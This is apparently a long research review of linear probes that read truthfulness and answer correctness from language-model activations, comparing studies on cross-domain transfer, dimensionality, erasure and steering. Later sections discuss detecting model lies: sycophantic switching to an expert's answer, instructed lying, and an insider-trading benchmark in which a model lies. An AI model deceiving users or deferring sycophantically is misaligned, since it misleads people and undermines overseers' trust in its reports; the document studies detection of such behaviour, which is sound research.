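Adding negated statements is one way to stop a probe from settling on the wrong direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried training on more varied data. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained probes on 41 of them, and tested on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task not used in training. A hyperplane is the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between true and false, so a universal hyperplane would correspond to a single direction.

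In LLaMA2-7b-chat, a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA items. It averaged only 54% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on the 41 datasets raised that average to 69%, or 70% with a difference-of-means probe. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 65%. In Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%, compared with 59% for asking the model.

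Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, whereas ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. A small extension of the two-direction model would explain this. Suppose the difference of means for dataset k is t_G + s_k, where s_k is peculiar to that dataset. Averaging over n datasets gives

t_G + (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n.

If the s_k have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the second part shrinks to about 1/√n of the length of a single s_k. With 41 datasets, that is less than a sixth. More examples from the same dataset would only make the estimate of its s_k more precise. Affirmative and negated statements combine especially well because their extra parts, t_P and −t_P, cancel exactly, so two datasets can achieve a reduction that would otherwise take dozens.

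This account assumes that a shared t_G exists, but success after joint training does not by itself prove it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write convincing wrong answers for many of the datasets, including TriviaQA, one of the eight used for testing. A probe that had learned to recognize machine-written answers could therefore do well on some new tasks without detecting truth. The result also does not show that one direction in one layer is enough, because their probe combined outputs from several places in the model.

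None of the eight test datasets was formal. Three contained questions to answer from memory, two contained summaries of news articles, and three contained sentences or stories to continue correctly. In the last group, "correct" mostly means plausible rather than true. The 70% figure therefore measures transfer to several kinds of language task, but not what formal training data would contribute.

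### How many dimensions?

To say that truth occupies "a few" dimensions, we need to count them, which is difficult. Vicidomini compared a single axis, the main direction of difference between paired true and false statements, with a full logistic regression probe. On 45 pairs of common facts, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a mixture of more obscure and varied statements, the scores were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini takes the wider gap as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when the material is mixed or the model hasn't learned the facts. But a logistic regression probe also scores statements along a single direction, so the gap shows that the axis was not the best direction for the mixture, not that one direction was too few.

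Bhandari and colleagues tested the number of dimensions more directly, using the correctness of a model's own answers. They reduced Gemma-2-2b-it's 2,304-dimensional activations to the k directions along which the activations for TriviaQA questions varied most. They then trained a small non-linear probe on these reduced activations and tested it on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things.

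| Directions kept | TriviaQA (AUROC) | HaluEval (AUROC) | PopQA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | not significant |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | not significant |

With 64 directions, the probe kept most of its ability on TriviaQA and HaluEval but lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing on PopQA. If only the first two datasets had been tested, 64 directions would have seemed enough. The PopQA result is evidence that a plane doesn't capture everything that helps a correctness probe transfer.

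Bhandari and colleagues' experiment does not show that correctness occupies 256 dimensions. They ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, which need not be related to correctness. If all the information about correctness lay along the direction ranked 200th, an experiment of this kind would have to keep 200 directions to find it.

Their labels also complicate the count. The probe has to predict whether an appended "True" or "False" fits the answer, which depends on the product of the answer's correctness and the appended word, much like τ·p in the formula. If the activation holds the two only as separate terms, no linear probe can recover their product, but a non-linear one can calculate it. This calculation could explain some of the non-linear probe's advantage over linear ones, which is 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC on TriviaQA. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge they have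 not ruled this out.

Bhandari and colleagues counted dimensions in only one model, and their other results suggest that the count might not hold for other models. On PopQA, the non-linear probe with all dimensions had an AUROC of 0.65 for Gemma-2-2b-it, 0.68 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The models differed more when the researchers applied the TriviaQA probes at the end of the answer, without appending "True" or "False". The Gemma probe reached 0.70, but the non-linear probes for the other two models did not do significantly better than chance.

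### From formal statements to facts

Very little of the evidence for a shared subspace comes from testing transfer from formal to factual claims. Bürger and colleagues' 94% figure is for facts and lies, Liu and colleagues' test datasets contain no formal tasks, and Bhandari and colleagues use only factual questions. Vicidomini registered a prediction about statements whose truth a model has to compute, but left the question open. Of the researchers who have examined t_G and t_P, only Poulis and colleagues directly compare arithmetic with recalled facts.

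The two-direction model suggests that such a test should train the probe on negated equations as well as affirmative ones. Suppose arithmetic and facts share both t_G and t_P, which is unproven. A probe trained only on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" would find t_G + t_P and do well on "The city of Paris is in France", so success on affirmative facts would not show that it had isolated t_G. Marks and Tegmark's transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations has this limitation, because both sets of statements were affirmative. In a layer where t_P is stronger than t_G, the same probe would get "This compound does not damage the liver" backwards. Negated equations are easy to add, since a computer can label "37 + 15 is not 53" as easily as the original sum.

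## The case for separate correctness features in each domain

On both the one-direction and shared-subspace views, a model's activations mark a true sum and a true fact in some common way. There is reason to doubt this, at least for answers the model produces itself, because the signs of a mistake may differ between the two. When a model names the capital of a state such as Connecticut, it draws on its training text, and a mistake is more likely if the subject is obscure. When it multiplies 531 by 955, it probably has to calculate the answer rather than recall it, so a better warning would be a sign that some step went wrong. A feature that registers obscure subjects need not register faulty steps, so a probe trained on one kind of mistake could miss the other.

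### Seven datasets, seven directions

Azizian and colleagues at Apple present the most detailed evidence for this view. They tested three models (Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini) on seven datasets. NQ and SimpleQA contain general knowledge questions. TriviaQA and SQuAD also cover general topics, but include a passage to read. BioASQ is about biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K contains harder mathematical word problems. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations at the token that ends the model's answer, then tested it on the other six.

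Probes transferred well among the three factual recall sets (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but poorly between those sets and the mathematics sets, in both directions. Transfer was also poor between BioASQ and the other sets, even though BioASQ's questions are factual, so the divide is not simply between formal and factual material. The main results come from the last layer of the Qwen model, but the pattern was similar in the other two models, at an earlier layer, and one token earlier in the answer.

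The probes' directions also differed. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well, were above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the pairs below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but that is a loose use of the term, since 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Across all pairs, probes with more similar directions lost less performance when applied to the other dataset. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in this loss.

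To see which coordinates each probe relies on, Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, by minimizing

average of log(1 + e^(−y(θ · h + b))) + λ‖θ‖₁.

Here y is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, b sets the cut-off, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The last term penalizes every nonzero weight, so the probe keeps only the coordinates it needs. These probes worked about as well as the ordinary ones. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30%. The low overlap is limited evidence for separate features. When several coordinates contain the same information, the penalty may keep any one of them, so two probes could detect the same feature through different coordinates. Even TriviaQA and NQ, the pair that transferred well, had mostly different coordinates.

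Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because the activations for each task form a separate cluster, and correct and incorrect answers within a cluster differ less than the clusters do from each other. Separate clusters alone would not lower AUROC. Suppose every GSM8K activation were a TriviaQA activation plus some fixed vector c. This shift would add θ · c to every score from a probe with weights θ, so the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, would not change. For AUROC to fall, the difference between correct and incorrect answers must also vary between clusters.

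### Training on six tasks to serve a seventh

Liu and colleagues had found that training on many datasets helps a probe on new ones, but a broader training set did not solve the problem for Azizian and colleagues, who trained a probe on six of their tasks and tested it on the seventh. Whichever task they left out, the probe did substantially worse on it than a probe trained on that task.

They then tested whether the six directions contained the seventh in some combination. They restricted the new probe to

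θ_α = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

where θ₁ to θ₆ are the probes for the other tasks, and chose the six multipliers using labeled examples from the target task. This is a generous test, since anyone who needs transfer has no such labels. The combined probe still fell short of one trained freely on the target. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the target's direction lies outside the span of the others, meaning that no weighted sum of them produces it.

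That conclusion holds for the best direction on each dataset, but it doesn't rule out a shared component. A free probe has 3,584 adjustable weights, compared with six for the combined probe, so it can fit quirks of the target dataset, such as a type of question the model always gets wrong. It would therefore score higher even if the six directions contained everything that correctness has in common across tasks.

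A more flexible probe did not help either. The researchers trained 16 small neural networks, with a gate that selected which of them handled each activation. On a task left out of training, this mixture did about as well as a plain linear probe trained on the same six tasks. It did worse than a probe trained on the left-out task itself, even when the researchers chose the mixture's settings using its results on that task.

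The same experiments also gave some evidence against separate features. A single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the seven specialized probes, and so did a probe made by adding up the specialized probes' weights. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But overlapping directions would interfere only if they opposed each other, and would otherwise reinforce each other. Ying and colleagues also found that one probe could do well on all their domains, and they infer that probes transfer poorly because they recover a general direction incompletely.

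### The cost of avoiding false approvals

Azizian and colleagues measured the practical effect of poor transfer by setting a limit on errors. Suppose a probe approves an answer when its score exceeds a cut-off, and the user wants it to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on a task it has never seen. They compared the probe's default cut-off with two versions of conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to choose a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. The standard version assumes that new questions resemble the labeled ones, while the multi-task version allows for differences between tasks.

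| Cut-off | Wrong answers approved (mean) | Wrong answers approved (80th percentile) | Correct answers approved (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The default cut-off approved close to the 30% limit of wrong answers on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it approved at least 69%. Only the multi-task version kept the 80th percentile of this rate under 30%, and it did so by rejecting about three quarters of the correct answers. Some of that loss comes from excess caution, because it approved 9% of wrong answers when it could have approved 30%. Some signal also survived the change of task, because the probe approved 24% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, whereas a probe with no information would approve both equally often.

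### Transfer that reduces to confidence

To find out what the surviving signal is, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks included trivia, film roles, mathematical word problems, film reviews, and sentences where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. They measured transfer leniently, taking the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards counted as a success and no score could fall below 0.5. By this measure, transfer was widespread, with most pairs of datasets above 0.5.

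Orgad and colleagues then compared the probes with a much simpler method, which predicts whether an answer is correct from the lowest logit among its tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible token before outputting one, and a low logit for a token in the answer suggests that the model was not confident in it. Transferred probes rarely did better than this method.

The probes did do better on their own datasets. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC was 0.92 on the mathematics problems, against 0.71 for the logit method, and 0.85 against 0.75 on TriviaQA. So the activations contain information about correctness beyond the model's confidence in its words, but little of that extra information transfers to other tasks. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, with probes transferring among the factual recall sets and among the common-sense sets. Orgad and colleagues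 therefore call the encoding of truthfulness "skill-specific". They also report asymmetric transfer from TriviaQA to mathematics, which they can't explain. A researcher who starts from formal labels needs transfer from mathematics to factual questions.

### Predicting mistakes from the question alone

If factual and mathematical mistakes have different warning signs, those signs may also appear at different times. An obscure subject is apparent by the end of the question, while a faulty step can't show up until the model takes it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used only activations from the last token of the question. They fitted a difference-of-means direction to separate TriviaQA questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong, then applied it to other datasets. The table shows the AUROC on four of their six datasets.

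| Model | TriviaQA | City locations | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions, but their results for simple sums do not fit this. For five of the six models, the trivia direction did better on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" than on trivia. The trivia direction transferred to these short calculations but not to word problems.

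The trivia direction could do this by detecting questions the model is likely to get wrong. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about people's birth years, those for Darwin and Einstein scored highest. Its answer for A. A. Milne also scored high, though it was wrong by ten years, which suggests that the score follows fame more closely than correctness. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored lowest. A sum with large numbers might look difficult in the same way, but the difficulty of a GSM8K problem depends more on a chain of steps that the model hasn't yet taken. The examples in the prompts also showed only final answers, which encouraged models to answer without writing out their working, and the models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right.

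GSM8K questions contained only a weak signal, and the trivia direction missed almost all of it. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of its problems correctly, depending on the model, while the trivia direction stayed at 50%. The choice of layer explains part of the failure. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, moving from layer 76, the best for trivia, to layer 32 raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.50 to 0.63. The 0.63 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose layer 32 for its score on GSM8K.

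### What only the model's own activations contain

A comparison between models gives a more direct reason to think that the two signals differ in kind. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's do. For example, two probes can be trained to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B will answer a question correctly. One uses Llama's activations at the end of the question, and the other uses Gemma-2-9B's activations on the same question. If the first probe does better, Llama's activations contain information about whether Llama will be right that Gemma's lack.

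Across all questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well in most cases. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma is about to fail is also a good sign that Llama will. This overlap could hide any information specific to Llama. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

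On these questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over another model's activations on factual material. The advantage was statistically significant for all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. On two mathematics datasets, MATH and GSM1K, the other model's activations did about as well or better.

We would expect this result if the probes depend on different signals. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its own training, and its own activations are the best evidence of whether it has retrieved that fact. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem, so any similar model's activations can reflect it. A probe trained on mathematics would learn to detect hard problems, and nothing in its training would teach it to detect retrieval. The pattern across layers supports this explanation. The advantage on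 factual questions appeared in the early to middle layers and grew from there, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts gradually, while mathematics showed no consistent advantage at any depth.

These probes read a model's activations at the end of the question, before it calculates an answer, so they can't show whether later activations indicate a mistake. Data from Orgad and colleagues suggest that much of the signal in mathematics appears after the question. The table compares probes at the end of the question with probes at the last token of the answer itself.

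| Model | TriviaQA, question | TriviaQA, answer | Mathematics, question | Mathematics, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Probing after the answer instead of at the end of the question raises the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 on trivia and by 0.13 to 0.23 on mathematics. Part of the later signal is the model's confidence in its answer, which the logit method also captures. But a probe trained at the end of a calculation can use information that is barely present when the question ends, and a trivia question may never produce similar information.

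Repeated mistakes also differ between the two domains. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to identify questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Caerleon 29 times out of 30. The correct answer is Blaenavon. On trivia, probes for such cases had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers. On mathematics, probes for repeated mistakes reached 0.69 to 0.91, about the same as the 0.69 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers. Repeated factual errors seem to be harder for probes to detect than repeated calculation errors.

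### Failures among factual questions

Separate features for each domain would explain why a mathematics probe fails on facts, but probes trained on one set of facts also fail on another. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on each of three sets of factual questions and tested them on the other two. The sets were TriviaQA, PopQA and ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. As in the work on question-only probes, the activations came from before the model began to answer.

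Kazei measured each probe's margin, its accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the more common label in the test set. In Llama 3.2 3B, probes had an average margin of 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and 15.2 on the others, so they retained 81% of the margin. In the other two models the transferred margin was negative, at −54% of the original for Gemma 2 2B and −14% for Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen figure means little because its probes had almost no margin on their own datasets. Gemma's is more informative because its probes worked better than Qwen's on their own datasets but failed on the others.

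A probe with a negative margin may still rank correct answers above wrong ones. The margin is based on accuracy, which depends on the cut-off as well as the direction, and Kazei did not refit the cut-off. If a model answers far fewer questions correctly on PopQA than on TriviaQA, a probe trained on TriviaQA may label too many PopQA answers as correct even if it ranks them well. Gemma's two sharpest drops both occurred with PopQA as the target.

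Kazei thinks Llama's better transfer may come from its training. Llama 3's developers included a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Size is a less likely explanation. On PopQA, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the best text-only baseline by 5.8 points. The smaller Qwen model beat it by 4.4 points, and Llama by 24.9. But the models differ in family as well as training, and no one has compared versions of the same model with and without the refusal training.

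Probes can fail to transfer even from TriviaQA to PopQA, which both test factual recall. This makes poor transfer weaker evidence that each domain has its own correctness feature. A probe trained on TriviaQA may have learned which topics or types of question the model gets wrong in that dataset, and a probe trained on mathematics could fail on facts for the same reason. To show that the domain matters, researchers would need to find that probes transfer worse from mathematics to facts than between equally dissimilar sets of facts.

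### Mistakes and false statements

The main objection to this case is that all its evidence concerns answer correctness, so it may not apply to the truth of statements. When Mistral-7b-instruct wrongly answers "Caerleon", it has probably learned a false association, and it may have learned nothing that contradicts it. A statement-truth probe would then tend to score "Caerleon became a World Heritage Site in 2000" as true. To detect the error, an answer-correctness probe has to use some other cue, such as an obscure subject, a low-confidence token or a hard problem, and these cues vary from task to task.

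Statement probes do seem to transfer better than answer probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and, less strongly, on question answering. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well from number comparisons to Spanish translations, whereas probes for answers to mathematical problems transferred poorly to factual questions. But comparing sixty-one with seventy-four is far easier than solving a GSM8K problem, so difficulty could explain the contrast as well as the labels could. A fairer test would present correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems as statements, then compare a probe trained on those statements with one trained on the model's own answers.

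The reply also matters less for some uses. Screening claims in a published paper requires a probe that detects whether statements are true. But someone who asks a model whether a new compound damages the liver, and wants a warning if the answer is wrong, needs a probe that detects the model's own mistakes. The evidence of poor transfer applies directly to that probe.

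## The case for a mix of general and domain-specific directions

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations, while Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between mathematics and general knowledge. Ying and colleagues argue that a single model can produce both results because it has truth directions at every level of generality. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

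A probe trained on one domain can use any direction that helps it classify the training examples. It usually learns a blend of general and domain-specific directions, and the blend determines how well it transfers. A general direction may therefore exist even when transfer is poor, because the probe may have only partly recovered it, and domain-specific directions may exist even when transfer is good, because the probe may have given them little weight.

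### Five kinds of statement

To test the hypothesis, Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five types.

| Type | True | False | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O" | The same, with "CO₂" | about 1,200 |
| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" | "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes" | about 1,200 |
| Logical | "99 < 100" | "99 < 90" | about 1,200 |
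| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly" | "Peter Pan cannot fly" | about 1,200 |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information," judged "not wrong" | The same action, judged "wrong" | 4,000 |

The ethical examples come from an older dataset of everyday actions. For the other four types, the researchers asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro for true claims and then false versions of them, which add a "not", change a quantity or substitute wrong information. The researchers then removed poor or ambiguous items by hand.

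Ying and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. In each prompt, a user asks for a fact and the assistant's reply is one of the statements, except for the ethical type, where the user describes an action and the reply judges it. The probe is a logistic regression on the average activation across the reply, at layer 33. They chose this setup because it gave the best transfer among the five types, so the transfer scores are probably a little higher than a setup chosen in advance would have given.

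### Transfer between logic and facts

The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new statements of the type they were trained on, and they transferred well to the other four types. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical statements. Transfer was also high from logical statements to empirical ones and vice versa. These results support training on formal labels, and they extend Marks and Tegmark's result from translations of Spanish words to a wide range of facts. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

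The logical statements are very simple, though. They include comparisons such as "99 < 100" and textbook rules such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". A model can recall such rules from its training text much as it recalls the capital of France, so this may be transfer from one kind of recall to another. Formal labels are most useful for statements nobody has written down before, such as the result of a long calculation, and the dataset has few if any of those.

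The wording may also have helped the probes. Because Gemini wrote true claims first and then negated them, "not" probably appears more often in the false statements than in the true ones. A probe that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would do better on all four model-written types. The probes also transferred to the ethical examples, which are a partial check because "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written statements may contain such misleading cues.

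### Giving in to the user

The same probes failed when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who believed that a particular answer was right. If the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with the model's reply to the same question and biography when the expert endorsed its original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both replies, so agreement alone doesn't reveal which is the lie.

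Probes trained on the five statement types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these replies. Probes trained on sycophantic replies also did poorly on definitions, with an AUROC of 0.60. The difference between formal and factual material can't explain the poor transfer, because the questions covered both, from abstract algebra and formal logic to anatomy and virology.

The labels are part of the difficulty because they record whether a reply contradicts the model's earlier answer, not whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Llama-3.3-70B gave in to the professor on 8.5% of questions, more often when it was less confident or when its first answer was wrong. Deferring to a professor when unsure can be reasonable, and if the professor's opinion has changed what the model represents as true, a truth probe shouldn't detect a lie. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only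 cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5. Keeping only cases where the first answer was correct gave much the same result. Neither filter guarantees that the model still represented its first answer as correct after reading the professor's view.

### Being told to lie

Another test separates what is true from what the user expects. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world," and the reply is a true or false statement. Because the user asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues label a false reply honest and a true reply a lie.

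Probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55 here too. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked only whether the reply met the user's expectations would score near 1, so neither property alone explains the result. In the ordinary prompts, where the user asks for a fact, a reply is true exactly when it meets the user's expectations, so a probe trained on them could have learned some of each property. The instruction may also have changed the activations. Poulis and colleagues found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness alters truth directions and how well probes transfer.

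A probe trained on the dishonest role-play had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, which would become about 0.72 if its labels were swapped. It was trained to score false statements above true ones, so this reversal suggests that it partly tracked literal truth. Reversals are common when probes are tested on new material. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on detecting models' lies, all five linear probes were significantly reversed on at least one new dataset.

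More flexible detectors also have trouble with new kinds of lies. Researchers at Anthropic elicited lies from models in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 for types of lies included in the training, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other types. Larger models without this training often did better when simply asked.

### The effect of post-training

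Probes seem to do worse on sycophantic replies in Llama-3.3-70B partly because of Meta's post-training. Post-training takes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and teaches it to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, using probes trained on all the statement types except ethical ones. On sycophantic replies, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe direction for sycophancy was also less similar to those for the other types in the chat models.

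Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their comparison shows that the shift accompanies post-training, but not that it causes sycophancy. The measured shift also depends on how the probe is fitted. In two Qwen models, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily than in their main experiment.

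In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found much better transfer between sycophancy and truth. In each prompt, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks the model to confirm it. Probes trained to distinguish prompts with right answers from those with wrong ones had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on a separate set of true and false statements in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest.

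Pandey's explanation is that probes fitted to the full activations, like those of Ying and colleagues, also learn features specific to one task, whereas a difference of means captures only what the tasks share. But the probes that reached 0.83 to 0.85 were also logistic regressions on full activations. A more likely reason is that the examples differ. Ying and colleagues used only lies in which the model accepted a wrong claim, and they took activations from the reply. Pandey took activations before the reply and included every wrong claim, whether or not the model then accepted it. One of the models, Gemma-2-2B, accepted only 28% of them, so a probe could partly have learned to detect that the model was about to disagree.

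Pandey also compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In 12 models, 40% to 87% of the heads that responded most to a user's mistake were also among those that responded most to false statements. In six models, Pandey compared what the most important heads added to the activations for the two tasks, and the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. The spectrum hypothesis predicts this partial overlap.

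A model can become much less sycophantic while the relation between the two directions stays almost the same. Pandey's further training cut Mistral-7B's sycophancy rate from 28% to 2%, but the AUROC of a sycophancy probe on false statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836. This is consistent with the comparison of base and chat models, because the training was a small adjustment to a model that had already been through post-training.

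### Isolating the two extremes

A probe trained on all the domains together, sycophantic and instructed lies included, did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. To look for separate general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues started from such a probe and used a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It begins by fitting a probe to all domains and scaling its weights to a direction v of length 1. The next step removes that direction from every activation h:

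h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Every activation now has the value 0 along v, so a probe trained on h′ learns a new direction perpendicular to v. Repeating these steps gives a series of general directions. The procedure then repeats them on smaller groups of domains, to remove directions that only some domains share. Finally, it searches what remains for directions in each domain separately.

The first general direction was accurate in every domain, from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a benchmark in which a model trades on inside information and lies about it. The next four general directions also worked well across domains. After removing the shared directions (the paper gives their number as 14 in one place and 21 in another), the researchers still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

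The first general direction is least accurate on logical claims, the only purely formal type. This could be a problem for finding that direction using formal labels alone. If another direction separates logical claims better, a probe trained only on them will lean towards that one instead. The 0.85 is also not a transfer score, because the probe's training data included logical claims.

One of the smaller groups contains definitional, empirical and fictional statements but no logical ones. A model can judge statements of these three types mainly by recalling what it has read. The grouping suggests that they share some directions in addition to those they share with logical statements.

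Five general directions do not imply five separate truth features. In the earlier two-number example, logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). Removing it leaves only (1, 1), which mixes truth with sentence length but still gives an AUROC of about 0.65 if the lengths are spread evenly. The procedure would therefore count two perpendicular truth directions in an example with only one truth feature. Ying and colleagues note that this kind of projection is not an ideal way to erase a concept, and say they chose it because it yields several accurate directions.

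### Erasing one domain at a time

To find directions of intermediate generality, Ying and colleagues used another method, LEACE. It changes the activations as little as possible while making the average activation for true statements of one type equal the average for false ones, so that no linear probe can separate them. After applying LEACE to one type, they retrained probes on every domain and measured transfer again.

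Probes for the erased type fell to about 0.5, as intended, while probes for the other types still worked on their own domains. Some of these other probes still transferred to certain domains but failed completely on others they had handled before, and the failures depended on which type was erased.

In an invented example, a probe trained on logical statements scores 0.45 above chance on empirical ones, but only 0.10 above chance after researchers erase definitional truth. If the contributions of different directions add up, 0.35 of the original advantage came from directions that all three types of statement share, and the other 0.10 came from directions that logical and empirical statements share but definitional ones don't.

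Ying and colleagues applied this reasoning to all their transfer scores at once. They looked for the smallest set of directions that would account for the scores before and after erasure. Most of the directions in this set were shared by three to six domains, and few were fully general or fully specific. One group, for example, was shared by ethical, definitional and logical statements. However, the method makes this outcome more likely, because it penalizes the total number of directions regardless of how many domains share each one.

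The survival of the other types is also fairly weak evidence. For a label with two values, LEACE needs to remove only one of 8,192 dimensions. If two domains' truth directions differ even slightly, a retrained probe could therefore pass the test by using the difference that remains. The uneven transfer failures are better evidence because they show that different pairs of domains depend on different directions.

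### Steering the model's answers

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the isolated directions affect what a model outputs. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same kind, such as another person's name. For each question q, they measured the model's preference for the correct answer:

diff(q) = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q).

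For this experiment, they isolated 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, using older sets of factual statements and their own data. They then added one direction at a time to the activations at layer 15, always at the same strength, and recorded how much this difference changed.

The domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The changes were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and almost zero where it favored the wrong one. The domain-specific directions therefore reinforced what the model already knew but did not correct its mistakes. The most effective ones worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The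 general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

These effects are much smaller than those Marks and Tegmark reported, but the experiments measure different things. Marks and Tegmark changed the model's judgment of whether a statement in its prompt was true, whereas Ying and colleagues tried to change which answer the model gives from memory. A direction could affect such judgments but have little influence on answers from memory.

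Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for why the general direction reduced the model's preference for correct answers. One is that the test is purely factual, while the general direction also reflects differences between sycophantic and honest replies. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the preference even more, which supports this explanation. The other is that the general direction is only a sum of specific directions, and the model uses the specific ones. If so, a probe could use the sum to monitor the model, but adding the sum to the activations would not reliably make the model more truthful.

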